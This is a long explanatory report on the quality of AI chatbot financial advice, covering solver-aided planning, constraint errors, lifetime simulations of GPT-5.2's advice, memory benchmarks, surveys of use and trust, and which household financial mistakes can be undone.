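A solver can help a weak model a lot on logic puzzles, in which clues such as "the teacher lives next to the red house" determine who owns what. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on puzzles with exactly one solution. The models either solved the puzzles directly or translated the clues for a solver. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 53% directly and 85% with the solver. On the largest puzzles in that set, the solver raised its score from 0% to 52%.

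The solver's benefit depends on how well the model translates the problem. Another version of the same model, trained to reason at length, did worse with the solver (10%) than without it (28%), perhaps because it used up the 4,096 tokens the researchers allowed for each call.

Part of the benefit came from the solver's feedback. If the solver found no solution, the model had mistranslated a clue and had to loosen a constraint. If it found several, the model had left out a clue or translated one too weakly. This second check works only because each puzzle has a single solution. The couple have many acceptable plans, with a first sale anywhere from $100,000 to $143,800, so finding several doesn't suggest that a limit is missing.

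Current models write solver programs that run, but the resulting plans aren't always acceptable. *FrontierOR* (2026) tested this on 180 problems from research papers on subjects such as delivery routes and factory schedules. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote programs that ran on 99% of the problems but produced acceptable solutions for only 69% of the large cases. Those cases typically had about 40,000 unknowns, so much of the difficulty came from size, which is irrelevant to a household. But writing limits down incorrectly or leaving them out was also among the most frequent mistakes across all the models, and that would matter to the couple.

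The share of acceptable solutions on the hardest problems rose from 65% to 96% when a system of cooperating agents could revise the programs and see which limits each attempt broke. This feedback came from checkers that experts had reviewed against the original papers, so the checkers already included every limit. A couple asking a chatbot about withdrawals has no such checker unless someone has built one.

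### Correcting the answer afterwards

A different approach lets the model draft a plan freely and then uses a solver to move the draft inside the limits. Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, built such a system for investment portfolios. The model receives a list of 16 funds and a client profile and gives the percentage to hold in each fund. A program checks the draft against five caps. For a conservative client these are:

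| What the program measures | Cap for a conservative client |
|---|---|
| Yearly volatility | 6% |
| Average fund fee | 0.20% a year |
| Sum of the squared shares | 0.12 |
| Largest single fund | 25% |
| Largest single sector | 30% |

If the draft breaks a cap, a solver looks for the acceptable portfolio closest to it. Writing dᵢ for the draft's share in fund i and wᵢ for the corrected share, it minimises

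(w₁ − d₁)² + (w₂ − d₂)² + … + (w₁₆ − d₁₆)²

subject to all five caps, with a small extra penalty on volatility. The square root of this sum is the correction distance.

The researchers tested three small or older models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B) with prompts designed to push them towards bad portfolios, for example by telling them to strongly prefer technology shares. Of the 189 drafts, 67.2% broke at least one cap. Asking the model to criticise its own draft, or taking the best of five, lowered the rate, but neither method brought it below 48% for any model. After correction, none of the portfolios broke a cap.

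That last result is expected because the solver enforces the caps whenever an acceptable portfolio exists. The size of the corrections is more informative. The median distance was 0.066, equivalent to moving about 5% of the money from one fund to another, but this includes the drafts that needed no correction. Every draft for a conservative client broke a cap, and the average correction for these drafts ranged from 0.22 to 0.46 depending on the model and prompt. Corrections of that size move at least 16% to 33% of the money, so the solver determined a large part of these clients' portfolios.

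The caps can also be questionable. One draft for a conservative client put everything into a single fund that holds a broad range of American bonds. The draft broke the caps on single funds and on squared shares, which treat a fund of thousands of bonds as one concentrated holding. The cap on squared shares alone requires at least nine funds. A client might well benefit from other assets, but the program would have rejected the draft even if the bond fund had suited that client perfectly.

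The study did not cover taxes or access to cash. Applying its method to the couple shows why the closest acceptable plan may be a poor one. Suppose a chatbot drafts the equal-withdrawal plan, which takes $102,500 from the retirement accounts in 2027, and a solver makes the smallest change that satisfies the limits. The solver would reduce the withdrawal to about $62,800 and add about $42,700 of fund sales, which would put the couple's income at exactly $86,560.

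This plan is permissible, but the couple would owe $3,045 in income tax and $8,846 as their share of the insurance premium. If they sold $102,500 of funds instead, they would owe no income tax and at most $5,174 of the premium. The plan therefore leaves them at least $6,700 worse off in 2027, and they would lose the whole credit if they received one more dollar of dividends. A correction that stays close to the draft also keeps the draft's bad idea. The solver would have found a much better plan if it had ignored the draft and minimised the couple's total cost.

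### A limit on losses depends on a forecast

A program can easily check the income ceiling because income is a sum. A limit on losses is harder to check, since nobody knows in advance how far a portfolio will fall.

*PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) tested ten models from Chinese developers on isolated questions and on a series of portfolio decisions. When a question supplied the necessary statistics, the models divided money between two assets almost perfectly, with average scores of 0.96 to 1.00. In the series, they received new market data each month or week, interpreted it and set portfolio weights for conservative, balanced and aggressive clients, without tools such as a solver.

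The researchers compared each portfolio with one that held every asset in equal amounts. They used the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return above that of cash, divided by its volatility. The models' portfolios had the higher ratio in 65 of 120 cases, or 54.2%. They did better in most cases in 2015–16 and 2020, half in 2024 and none in 2022.

Equal weighting is a hard benchmark to beat, so this result is less damning than it looks. Portfolios calculated by a solver can also do worse than equal weighting. In 2024, the portfolio with the lowest estimated volatility, which a solver can calculate exactly, lost 0.8% while equal weighting gained 10.8%. The calculation was correct, but minimising volatility was the wrong objective for anyone who wanted growth.

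The results for conservative clients are more relevant to household advice. Every model kept losses within the client's limit in the calm period, but each broke the conservative limit at least once in the three historical crises that Zhao and colleagues replayed. The calm-period portfolios put too much weight on assets that tend to fall together, even though they held 73 assets on average. Holding the same assets in equal amounts within each class would have reduced estimated volatility by 8.5% on average.

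A household can avoid some of this difficulty by not relying on a forecast when it needs a fixed sum. If the couple already hold the $90,000 in cash, they don't need to estimate how far a mixed portfolio might fall before they pay the deposit.

### Deciding which limits belong in the problem

Lengthy reasoning, solvers and corrections all depend on the list of limits, and an incomplete list can make a bad plan look proven. Suppose a model writes a solver program that minimises the couple's income tax, covers their spending and secures the deposit, but leaves out the insurance credit. The solver could return a plan to sell $205,000 of funds in 2027 and label it optimal, although the couple would lose the credit in both years.

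The program would run without an error message, so nobody would have a reason to look for a mistake. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) notes that existing systems usually start debugging only when the code crashes. It reports that missing limits accounted for 37% of errors on one set of optimisation problems and 20% on another. *OptArgus* (2026), which sorts such errors into types, has a category for missing implicit constraints that includes eligibility rules. The couple's income ceiling belongs in this category because it follows from how they buy insurance, and they may never mention it.

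A checker can find some missing limits by changing the numbers in a problem and watching how the solution responds, as Li and Hai (2026) do in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. For example, more money should never make the best plan worse, and an impossible demand should make the program report that no plan exists. For the couple, a checker could lower the income ceiling to $1,000. Their dividends alone exceed that, so a correct program must report that no plan exists. A program that still returns a plan does not enforce the ceiling.

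These tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct programs, whereas an earlier method flagged 55% of them. The tests caught 56% of the main kinds of error that the researchers planted, and 40% of the errors that left the final result unchanged. But they work by changing numbers in the problem's description, so they can't check the ceiling if neither the couple nor the model has mentioned it.

Better optimisation can't add a limit that nobody has thought of, but a developer could maintain a list of limits and the facts that trigger each one. Retiring before 65, for example, would always trigger a check on insurance. Li and Hai's tests could then check that the program uses the listed limits. None of these studies tested this approach for household finance.

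### Trading one limit against another

Even a complete list of limits usually leaves more than one acceptable plan. The couple could remove nearly all the market risk by selling $175,000 of funds in 2027 and taking the last $30,000 from the retirement accounts in 2028.

| | Equal fund sales | Most of the sales in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund sales, 2027 and 2028 | $102,500 and $102,500 | $175,000 and $0 |
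| Retirement withdrawals | None | $30,000 in 2028 |
| Household income | $50,625 and $49,088 | $83,250 and $31,875 |
| Income tax | $0 | $0 |
| Needed money left in shares after the first sale | $102,500 | $0, if the retirement accounts hold $30,000 outside shares |
| Smallest gap between income and a limit | $19,225 | $2,012 |

Both plans meet every limit. The second protects the couple from a fall in share prices, but it raises their 2027 income, which adds at least $3,300 to their insurance costs that year. They would get some of this back in 2028, when a lower income brings a larger credit. The second plan also puts their 2027 income much closer to the ceiling, so an unexpected payout from the funds could push them over it.

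A solver can calculate what the extra safety costs, but it can choose between the plans only if someone has already put a value on safety. If a language model writes the objective as "minimise tax", the two plans rank equally. If the model writes "minimise insurance costs and tax", the solver picks the plan that leaves the couple exposed to market risk. The couple might never see the line of code that sets the objective.

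Some limits are firmer than others. Federal law sets the ceiling, but the couple chose the $35,000 reserve and could live with $30,000. If an unusually bad year left no plan that met every limit, someone would have to decide which one to relax. Vasileva gave fifteen models sets of contradictory writing rules and found that they all tended to sacrifice the same kinds of rule. For instance, they kept a ban on digits and dropped a rule that required numbers. A chatbot might likewise settle a conflict between the couple's reserve and their insurance credit by habit. It would do better to tell them that no plan meets every limit, explain what they would lose by relaxing each one, and ask which they would rather give up.

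## Keeping the plan right as circumstances change

Selling $102,500 of funds in each of two years solves the hypothetical couple's problem for 2027 and 2028. A few years later, once both are 65 and on Medicare, the $86,560 income ceiling for the insurance credit will no longer matter to them. They can then draw on their retirement accounts more freely, and perhaps should, because from age 75 federal law will require them to withdraw a minimum amount each year and pay tax on it. A chatbot that still advised them to keep their income under the ceiling would be giving them outdated advice.

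A younger household's most important financial constraint can change suddenly. Someone who loses a job, for example, needs cash more than growth. Testing a single answer can't show whether a chatbot adjusts its advice to such changes, so researchers have to follow the advice for years and compare the result with a standard. Economists mostly use the life cycle model for this.

### What the life cycle model prescribes

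The household in a life cycle model earns an uncertain income, may lose its job, and doesn't know how its investments will do or how long it will live. Each year it chooses how much to spend and how to invest the rest. The best plan maximises the expected value of

u(c₀) + β u(c₁) + β² u(c₂) + …, where u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the household's spending in each year of its life. The discount factor β measures patience. When β is 0.96, the household values satisfaction next year 4% less than satisfaction now. Risk aversion, γ, is the same quantity as in Merton's formula for the share to hold in stocks.

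An extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to a household that spends c. If γ is 5, halving the household's spending makes an extra dollar 2⁵, or 32, times as valuable. The household therefore gains a lot by moving money from good years to bad ones. It should keep its spending steady even when its income varies, by saving while it earns and drawing on those savings in retirement. It should hold a buffer against lost income, because it can't borrow in the model. It should also rebalance, selling some shares after they rise and buying some after they fall, since one good year in the market hardly changes the mix that suits it.

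The right mix of investments changes with age because future pay works rather like a safe asset. Suppose a household wants 40% of its total wealth, including future earnings, in shares. At 30 it has $100,000 saved and future earnings worth $900,000, so it wants $400,000 in shares and should put all its savings there. At 60 it has $800,000 saved and future earnings worth $200,000. It still wants $400,000 in shares, but that is now half of its savings.

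A computer solves the model backwards. In the last possible year of life, the best choice is to spend everything. The computer uses that result to work out the best choice for the year before, for every combination of savings, income and job status, and continues back to the first year of work. The solution gives the best choice for every situation the household might be in, so it works without any record of earlier advice.

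### Following a chatbot's advice from 22 to 89

Choukhmane and colleagues used a model of this kind to find out what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice all their lives. They started with prompts from 952 American adults, who each described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each simulated year, a program drew the prompts of a respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own and sent everything to GPT-5.2. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the reply into dollar amounts. The program then drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random and updated the person's savings.

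In one example, a 26-year-old earns $62,223 after tax and has $24,380 saved. The prompt came from someone who found it hard to justify spending and wanted to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing 15% to 25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, including $12,445 in diversified share funds.

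GPT-5.2 adds more noise than the translation does. Running the same prompt through the whole process five times typically gave a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points in the recommended share in stocks, compared with 1.6 points when only the translation of one reply was repeated. On the couple's $1,060,000, 6.5 points is about $69,000, so a household that asks again every year could move a good deal of money for no reason.

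### Better than what people do now

A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and the average allocation to stocks was around 30%. In every age group, more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Following GPT-5.2's advice for one year would raise the proportion who own stocks by 5 to 10 percentage points and the average allocation to stocks by about 5 percentage points.

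The change is much larger for the simulated people, who follow the advice every year from the age of 22. Virtually all of them have more than $10,000 by 30, and nearly all own stocks. Their average allocation to stocks is about 65% and declines after 45, though less steeply than the theory prescribes. Almost all of their stock holdings are in diversified funds. Those who hold individual stocks keep only 2% to 3% of their wealth in them, as do those who hold riskier assets such as crypto and gold.

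GPT-5.2 also adjusted its advice sensibly in response to people's worries. When people mentioned inflation or a recession, it raised the recommended saving rate by about 4 points and cut the share in stocks by 2. When they mentioned financial hardship, it lowered the saving rate by about 10 points. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Taha Choukhmane told Vereckey that the team was "somewhat surprised by how good the advice was", given the kind of questions people had asked.

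The lifetime comparison, however, overstates the benefit of the advice. The simulated people follow every recommendation and never face a medical bill or a broken car, whereas the respondents' savings reflect every setback in their lives. The one-year comparison is fairer and shows modest gains.

### When the salary stops

After a job loss, simulated income falls by roughly half, and GPT-5.2's recommended spending falls by a similar proportion. In the life cycle model, spending barely falls, because people use their savings. The averages for people in their forties show how large the difference is:

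| Average at ages 40 to 49 | Following GPT-5.2 | Life cycle model |
|---|---|---|
| Spending while employed | $53,918 | $64,936 |
| Spending while unemployed | $21,539 | $48,613 |
| After-tax income while unemployed | $22,838 | $22,838 |
| Savings while unemployed | $487,529 | $583,203 |

Even in the life cycle model, spending differs between the employed and the unemployed, partly because the unemployed have less saved. But unemployed people who followed GPT-5.2's advice had nearly half a million dollars on average and still spent less than their unemployment benefits. Those in their thirties saved 9% of their income while out of work.

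This is odd, because GPT-5.2 emphasized emergency savings so heavily. Its replies mentioned having cash within reach 84% of the time, while only 6% of respondents did. The simulated people built the buffer as advised, but GPT-5.2 didn't advise them to use it when they lost their jobs.

Some caution is reasonable because the life cycle model treats all savings as money the household can spend tomorrow, while a real 45-year-old may have most of their savings in retirement accounts and owe a 10% penalty for early withdrawals. The household in the model also knows its odds of finding work within a year, which a real person doesn't. But these differences don't justify such a deep cut. The average unemployed person in the table would need about $31,000 from savings to keep spending $53,918. Including the penalty and 12% income tax, that would use only about 8% of their savings.

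### Too little spending in retirement

More than 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended to retirees were at or below 4% of their savings, while almost nobody in the life cycle model withdrew so little.

The figure comes from the 4% rule. As *A 4% withdrawal rate for American retirement spending* (2025) recounts, the planner William Bengen inferred that a retiree could safely withdraw 4% of their savings in the first year and then raise the dollar amount with inflation for 30 years. But in the simulation, GPT-5 Mini was instructed to interpret "4% rule" as withdrawing 4% of the person's current savings every year. Someone who does this never runs out of money. If their investments return 5% a year above inflation, each dollar of savings becomes $1.008 (0.96 × 1.05) after a year's withdrawal and growth, so they have more at 85 than they had at 65.

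The translation isn't the main cause, though. When GPT-5.2 gave dollar amounts directly, without the translation, 92% of withdrawals were still at or below 4%.

Whether this is too little depends on what the retiree wants. *A Tax-Efficient Model Predictive Control Policy for Retirement Funding* (2025) calculates withdrawals for a retiree who wants steady spending and a large bequest. But the respondents in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey rarely mentioned bequests.

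The researchers also worked out how patient a household would have to be for GPT-5.2's advice to be optimal. They solved the life cycle model for thousands of combinations of patience (β) and risk aversion (γ) and looked for the pair that best matched the savings and stock shares of the people who followed the advice. The best fit had an ordinary risk aversion of 5.3 but a β of 1.034, which means valuing next year's satisfaction 3.4% more than this year's, as few people do. One explanation the researchers offer is that GPT-5.2 recommends saving more because people usually save less than they are told to. If so, those who follow the advice exactly give up spending unnecessarily.

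### Round numbers and drifting portfolios

Of the recommended saving rates, 31% were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the saving amounts were multiples of $5,000. Rounding itself does little harm, since a household won't notice saving 10% when 11% would be ideal. It matters more because it suggests that the advice doesn't follow the household's situation closely, as heuristic collapse does within a single answer.

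Drift can do more damage. Suppose a household has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. If shares rise 25%, it has $75,000 in shares out of $115,000, or 65%, and has to sell $6,000 of shares to get back to 60%. If it does nothing through several good years, it enters the next crash with much more in shares than it chose.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the actual change in each simulated person's stock share with the change that market returns alone would have caused. In the life cycle model, the two changes were essentially unrelated because people reset their portfolios every year. Under GPT-5.2's advice, the actual change matched the market-driven change almost one for one. Real households do better, offsetting about half of the market-driven change in an earlier study that the paper cites. GPT-5.2 tended to advise people on where to put new savings and left their existing holdings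 alone.

Some of this inertia would be reasonable outside the simulation, which made rebalancing free by taxing investment returns at a flat rate. If the hypothetical couple sold taxable funds to rebalance, 45 cents of every dollar would count towards their income ceiling. They could avoid this by trading inside their retirement accounts, where a sale creates no taxable income. An adviser would need to know this distinction to advise them well, and the simulation didn't test it.

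When the researchers repeated the exercise with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, both models relied on simple rules, made deep cuts after job loss and let portfolios drift, as GPT-5.2 had. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting to imitate ordinary use of ChatGPT, and stronger models have come out since, so current models might do better when they reason at length.

### What a structured prompt repaired

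The researchers also replaced the respondents' prompts with one of their own. They gave GPT-5.2 the person's age, job status, income and balances, along with assumptions about returns, taxes and Social Security. They told the model to act in the client's best interest as an adviser trained in life cycle planning, and to think step by step.

| Problem | With the structured prompt |
|---|---|
| Spending cuts after job loss | Smaller, and spending recovered sooner |
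| Low spending in retirement | People ran down more of their savings |
| Round-number saving rates | Less common |
| Implied patience (β) | Fell from 1.034 to 0.990 |
| Drifting portfolios | Hardly changed |

In a separate test, the researchers kept the respondents' own wording but added all the balances and other facts. This barely changed the cuts after job loss or the drift. The missing figures were therefore not the main problem, and the improvement must have come mostly from the rest of the structured prompt, which changed several things at once. One line said that the client was single and did not care about wealth after death, which is practically an instruction to let retirees spend more. Nobody has tested the lines separately, so a user can't tell which of them to copy.

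The drift is more puzzling, because the structured prompt explicitly asked whether to transfer money between accounts. GPT-5.2 also had the balances, but it still left portfolios mostly unchanged.

### Different advice for different groups

Choukhmane and colleagues tested how much the wording of a question matters by rerunning the simulation with prompts from one group of respondents at a time. The simulated people had the same pay, job losses and market returns in every run, so any difference between runs could come only from the prompts and GPT-5.2's replies.

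| Prompts written by | Wealth at 60 | Average share in stocks | Total saved by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with lower rather than higher financial literacy | $46,000 (4.1%) less | 1.64 points lower | Slightly more |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice rather than those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) less | Nearly the same | 4.3% less |
| Women rather than men | $60,000 (4.1%) less | 2.94 points lower | Nearly the same |

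(Lower literacy means getting at least one of five test questions wrong.)

Less wealth doesn't always mean worse advice. People with fewer shares also took less risk, and GPT-5.2 already recommended more saving than the standard theory supports, so the group it told to save less may have enjoyed life more before 60. The differences are troubling if they are unrelated to what people need or want.

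The researchers could separate GPT-5.2's response to gender from the effect of what men and women wrote. They randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. Comparing the same kind of prompt under different labels isolates the first cause, and comparing prompts by men and women under the same label isolates the second.

A prompt that a woman wrote and that carried a female label led to a recommended share in diversified stocks 1.50 points lower than a man's prompt with a male label. Of this, 0.96 points, or about two-thirds, came from the content of the prompts. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategy, and women more about debt and safe places for savings. The other 0.54 points came from the label alone. (Vereckey applies this split to the gap in wealth at 60, but the experiment measured only a single year's advice.)

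The gender label's effect of 0.54 points is trivial for one user, because the advice already varies by 6.5 points by chance. Over many users, though, the chance variation averages out and the label's effect remains. The effect may come from an inference that women are less willing to take risks, or from a stereotype in the training text. Either way, gender is a crude substitute for asking users how much risk they are willing to take. Labels for race had almost no effect, possibly because developers train models to ignore explicit statements of race. The experiment can't rule out that models respond to subtler signs of race, such as a name or dialect.

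### Would memory and linked accounts help?

Several features of the study limit how well it applies to a household like the couple's. It left out housing, insurance and debt management, so it could not have covered their deposit or their income ceiling. It measured what happens to people who follow the advice but didn't test whether anyone would follow it. Each query also started a new conversation, so GPT-5.2 had no record of what it had recommended the year before, and the next year's prompt usually came from a different person with different worries.

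Real chatbots can increasingly draw on a user's history. ChatGPT's Finances feature, for example, stores financial memories and automatically updates linked accounts, according to OpenAI. Up-to-date balances alone would probably not fix the worst failures, since adding them to the prompts barely changed the advice. Memory might help more, because a chatbot that had recorded the household's target of 60% in shares could detect that the share had risen to 65%. Memory isn't strictly necessary, since the life cycle model rebalances without it, but it would let a chatbot that doesn't calculate a target compare current holdings with a recorded one.

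Memory only helps if the record stays correct, and keeping it correct is hard for models. *FinLifeBench* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 written banking conversations for each of 20 invented Korean customers. The customers mentioned changes in their lives in passing, as when someone checking on their salary said that it now came from a different company. Eleven models received the whole history up to a given point and had to list every life event and fill in a 34-item record of the customer's finances.

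After 15 conversations, the models identified 59% of the events along with the conversation that first revealed each one, but after 300 they identified 45%. When a later conversation had cast doubt on a fact without replacing it, the models marked the fact as possibly outdated only 10% of the time and as current 67% of the time. The models ran on low reasoning settings and had to produce a complete record, which is harder than answering one question. Still, a bank or chatbot that relies on such a record could easily miss a job loss that should change its advice.

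Many memory systems store short summaries instead of whole conversations, and these can lose the limits a user placed on a preference. *FinPerMA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented investors who lived through real events such as the 2020 crash. One model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 8 points lower with a summary-based system called Mem0 than with the full history on questions asked in ordinary periods, and 13 points lower just after a major shock. Another system recalled facts about as well as the full history did but was much worse at tracking preferences. The investors' reactions followed rules that the researchers had written, so the scores are weak evidence about real people. The weakness is still plausible, because a summary might keep "comfortable with risk" and drop the couple's explanation that this didn't apply to their deposit. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists related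 dangers, including a model that takes a user's calm in past downturns as proof that they can afford a riskier fund now.

Users can also mislead a chatbot by asking a question that assumes an old fact. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 everyday cases in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it, as when someone who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did well when asked directly whether an old fact still held. It did badly when the question took the old fact for granted:

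| How the later remark undermines the old fact | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact |
|---|---|---|
| It concerns the same matter (a new flat in another city) | 92% | 30% |
| It has a knock-on effect (a broken leg rules out cycling) | 69% | 14% |

The couple could run into the harder version if they mention at 65 that their Medicare cards have arrived, then ask a month later how to keep their income under $86,560. A chatbot may simply help them do it, and they would keep avoiding retirement withdrawals to protect a credit they no longer receive.

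Chao and colleagues built a memory system as a possible remedy. When a new fact arrives, the system looks for older facts it might affect and marks each one as still valid, replaced, outdated or uncertain. With this system, the small and old GPT-4o-mini improved from 8.7% to 68.0% overall, and it rejected about three-quarters of the questions with outdated assumptions. On ordinary requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, it acted on the change only 32% to 43% of the time.

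The date of the couple's move to Medicare is already known, so no such inference is needed. A chatbot that saves the income ceiling in 2027 could also save the date the ceiling stops applying.

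## Deciding how far to rely on an answer

A couple who get a withdrawal plan from a chatbot can follow it, check it or ignore it. Checking takes time, and a $150,000 fund sale warrants more of it than a grocery budget. How much checking a plan needs depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much a mistake would cost and whether the couple could undo it.

### Who asks chatbots about money

Estimates of how many adults use AI for financial guidance range from about one in seven to more than half, partly because pollsters ask different questions. The lowest American figure comes from the best sample, which Gallup drew from a panel it designed to represent the population. Morga's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) gives the sample size as 5,075 adults. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that three-quarters of Americans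 had looked for financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those had used AI tools, which is about 14% of all adults.

Other surveys give higher numbers. El Issa and Renter describe in *Data* a Harris Poll for the consumer finance site NerdWallet, which found that 26% of American adults had at some time asked a chatbot a money question. Bisaha reports that in a survey by JD Power, a data analytics company, 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the past three months. The three-month figure should be the lower one, so the two surveys must have measured different things or reached different kinds of people. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites a TD survey in which the share rose from 10% to more than half in a year, but that increase probably isn't all real.

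The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that about 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task. Of these, 72% had it summarise or explain information and 61% had it suggest what to do. The survey fed into a review of AI in consumer finance that Sheldon Mills led for the regulator. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) reports that 20% of people reviewing investments used AI to do so, as did 16% of those planning their taxes, but only 7% of those dealing with bills. People therefore use AI most for questions where constraints tend to interact.

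OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and other money matters. The company's figure doesn't separate people asking what an index fund is from people about to sell their shares in one.

### What users believe about accuracy and protection

Only a minority of people say they trust this advice. In Gallup's poll, 79% of Americans had at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise, while no more than 30% had any in AI's. In the British survey, 26% called tools such as ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among those already using AI for their finances, 57% called it reliable. Good experiences may have persuaded them, or they may have started using it because they already trusted it.

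People's beliefs about protection are less accurate. The FCA survey asked what they could do if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. In response, 40% correctly said they would have no formal route to redress, 39% didn't know, and 21% named a protection that doesn't exist. That last figure was 41% among people who used AI for their finances, who are the most exposed to a bad answer.

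The regulator found similar confusion among 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly believed financial information from AI is regulated, and 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI's output alone. (Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, gives the first figure as 40%.) Yet 73% knew AI can be inaccurate, and 86% understood they should check its sources.

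It is hard to establish how often people check AI advice before acting on it. Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% of British consumers who used AI to choose a financial product said they compared its advice with other information. Americans in the NerdWallet survey reported less checking. Of those who had acted on a chatbot's advice, 29% said they did more research online the last time they did so, 9% spoke to a financial adviser and 20% acted right away.

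### An experiment with savings accounts

The FCA ran an experiment with 9,305 British adults to test whether chatbot guidance leads to better choices, which surveys can't show. Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Money talks*. Each participant played a saver with an emergency fund who could put away £200 a month, would not touch these savings for a year and wanted the best interest rate without investing. They chose between an easy access account, a fixed term account, a cash ISA and a regular saver account, which was the right choice.

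Before choosing, participants could read guidance in one of three forms, which the researchers assigned at random:

| Guidance | Chose the right account | Answered questions about the accounts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers written by people | 49% | 85% |
| The same text plus a chatbot | 48% | 85% |
| The chatbot alone | 37% | 83% |

About a quarter of the people in the last group never opened the chatbot, so they saw no guidance. If they had picked one of the four accounts at random and everyone else had done as well as the first group, 43% of the last group would have chosen correctly. On that rough assumption, not opening the chatbot would explain about half of the fall. But even among people who opened the chatbot and clicked on a follow-up question, who were presumably some of the more interested participants, only 40% chose correctly.

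People in the chatbot group understood the accounts nearly as well as the others but still made worse choices. The couple might likewise understand capital gains, insurance credits and withdrawal rules separately but not see which sale is best when they all apply.

The chatbot groups, including the one that had done worse with a chatbot, were also more eager to use one for financial decisions in future. This is a good reason to discount surveys in which users call the advice helpful.

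The experiment is much weaker evidence of how well a current chatbot would do. Participants could only click on up to three set questions and read answers that a language model had written in advance, under instructions not to give financial advice. A live assistant that knew the saver's situation might have named the regular saver account. Ahmed and colleagues also changed the wording and the layout together, so they can't tell which change caused the harm.

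### What is known about losses

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much money people have lost by following chatbots' advice. The best-known figure comes from Pearl.com's 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 this way. PBS News' *take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) repeated the figure. Pearl.com sells answers from human experts, so it benefits when people distrust free answers from chatbots.

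The survey's design and results raise more doubts than its sponsor does. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as bad advice, and Pearl.com didn't ask how they had lost the money, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025). Only 20% of people said they had acted on financial advice from AI. If that figure and the share who lost money are both percentages of everyone surveyed, 95% of those who acted lost money, which is hard to believe. The survey also found that 21% said they were buying cryptocurrencies on AI's suggestion, more than had supposedly acted on any financial advice from it.

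The NerdWallet survey suggests a much smaller number. Of the 26% who had asked a chatbot about money, 27% had acted on the advice, and 29% of those said it hurt their finances the last time they did so. That is about 2% of American adults. Of those who acted, 39% said the advice had helped, and the rest noticed no effect. Only about 130 people in the survey had acted on advice, so these percentages are rough.

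Both surveys also rely on people to judge their own results, which people do badly. They will report a loss if they bought a sensible share fund just before a crash, but they won't report forfeiting a benefit they had never heard of. According to Fortune (2025), 80% of young adults who had used AI for financial advice said it helped, and over half had made a bad decision.

Documented cases are few. The OECD's *Romanian Taxpayers Penalized After Relying on AI Chatbot for Tax Advice* (2026) describes two people who misunderstood what they owed after chatbots gave them wrong answers, and then had to pay penalties and interest. Consumer advisers told the Mills Review of multiple cases of people making poor decisions based on inaccurate or incomplete information from AI, but the review doesn't give how many cases there were or how much money was involved.

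The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that losses are rare. If the couple exceed the income ceiling, they will get a bill for the insurance credit long after the conversation that caused it, and they may blame the insurer or the tax office. A finance professor writing for Live Science argues that obvious failures are safe because the user notices and looks for help. A user who gets a fluent wrong answer has no reason to look for help.

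### Which mistakes a household can undo

A household that gets a bad budget from a chatbot can change it next month. Some other steps are final as soon as the household takes them:

| Step | Can the household undo it? |
|---|---|
| Setting a monthly budget | Yes, the next month |
| Choosing an easy access savings account | Yes, at the cost of some interest |
| Withdrawing from an individual retirement account | Usually, by returning the money within 60 days, but only once in 12 months |
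| Selling taxable funds at a gain | No. It can buy the funds back, but the gain still counts as income |
| Converting retirement savings to a Roth account | No |
| Buying an annuity | Only briefly, often for 10 to 30 days in the United States |
| Giving up a British defined benefit pension | Almost never |

(Withdrawals from a Roth account are generally tax-free, but the household pays income tax on money it converts from a traditional account. An annuity turns a lump sum into a guaranteed income. A defined benefit pension pays an income for life that depends on salary and years of service.)

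PLANADVISER's *Nearly Half of Adults Praise ‘Superior’ AI Finance Information* reports that about one in eight respondents to a survey by BestMoney, a site that compares financial products, had taken "significant actions" in retirement planning based on information from AI.

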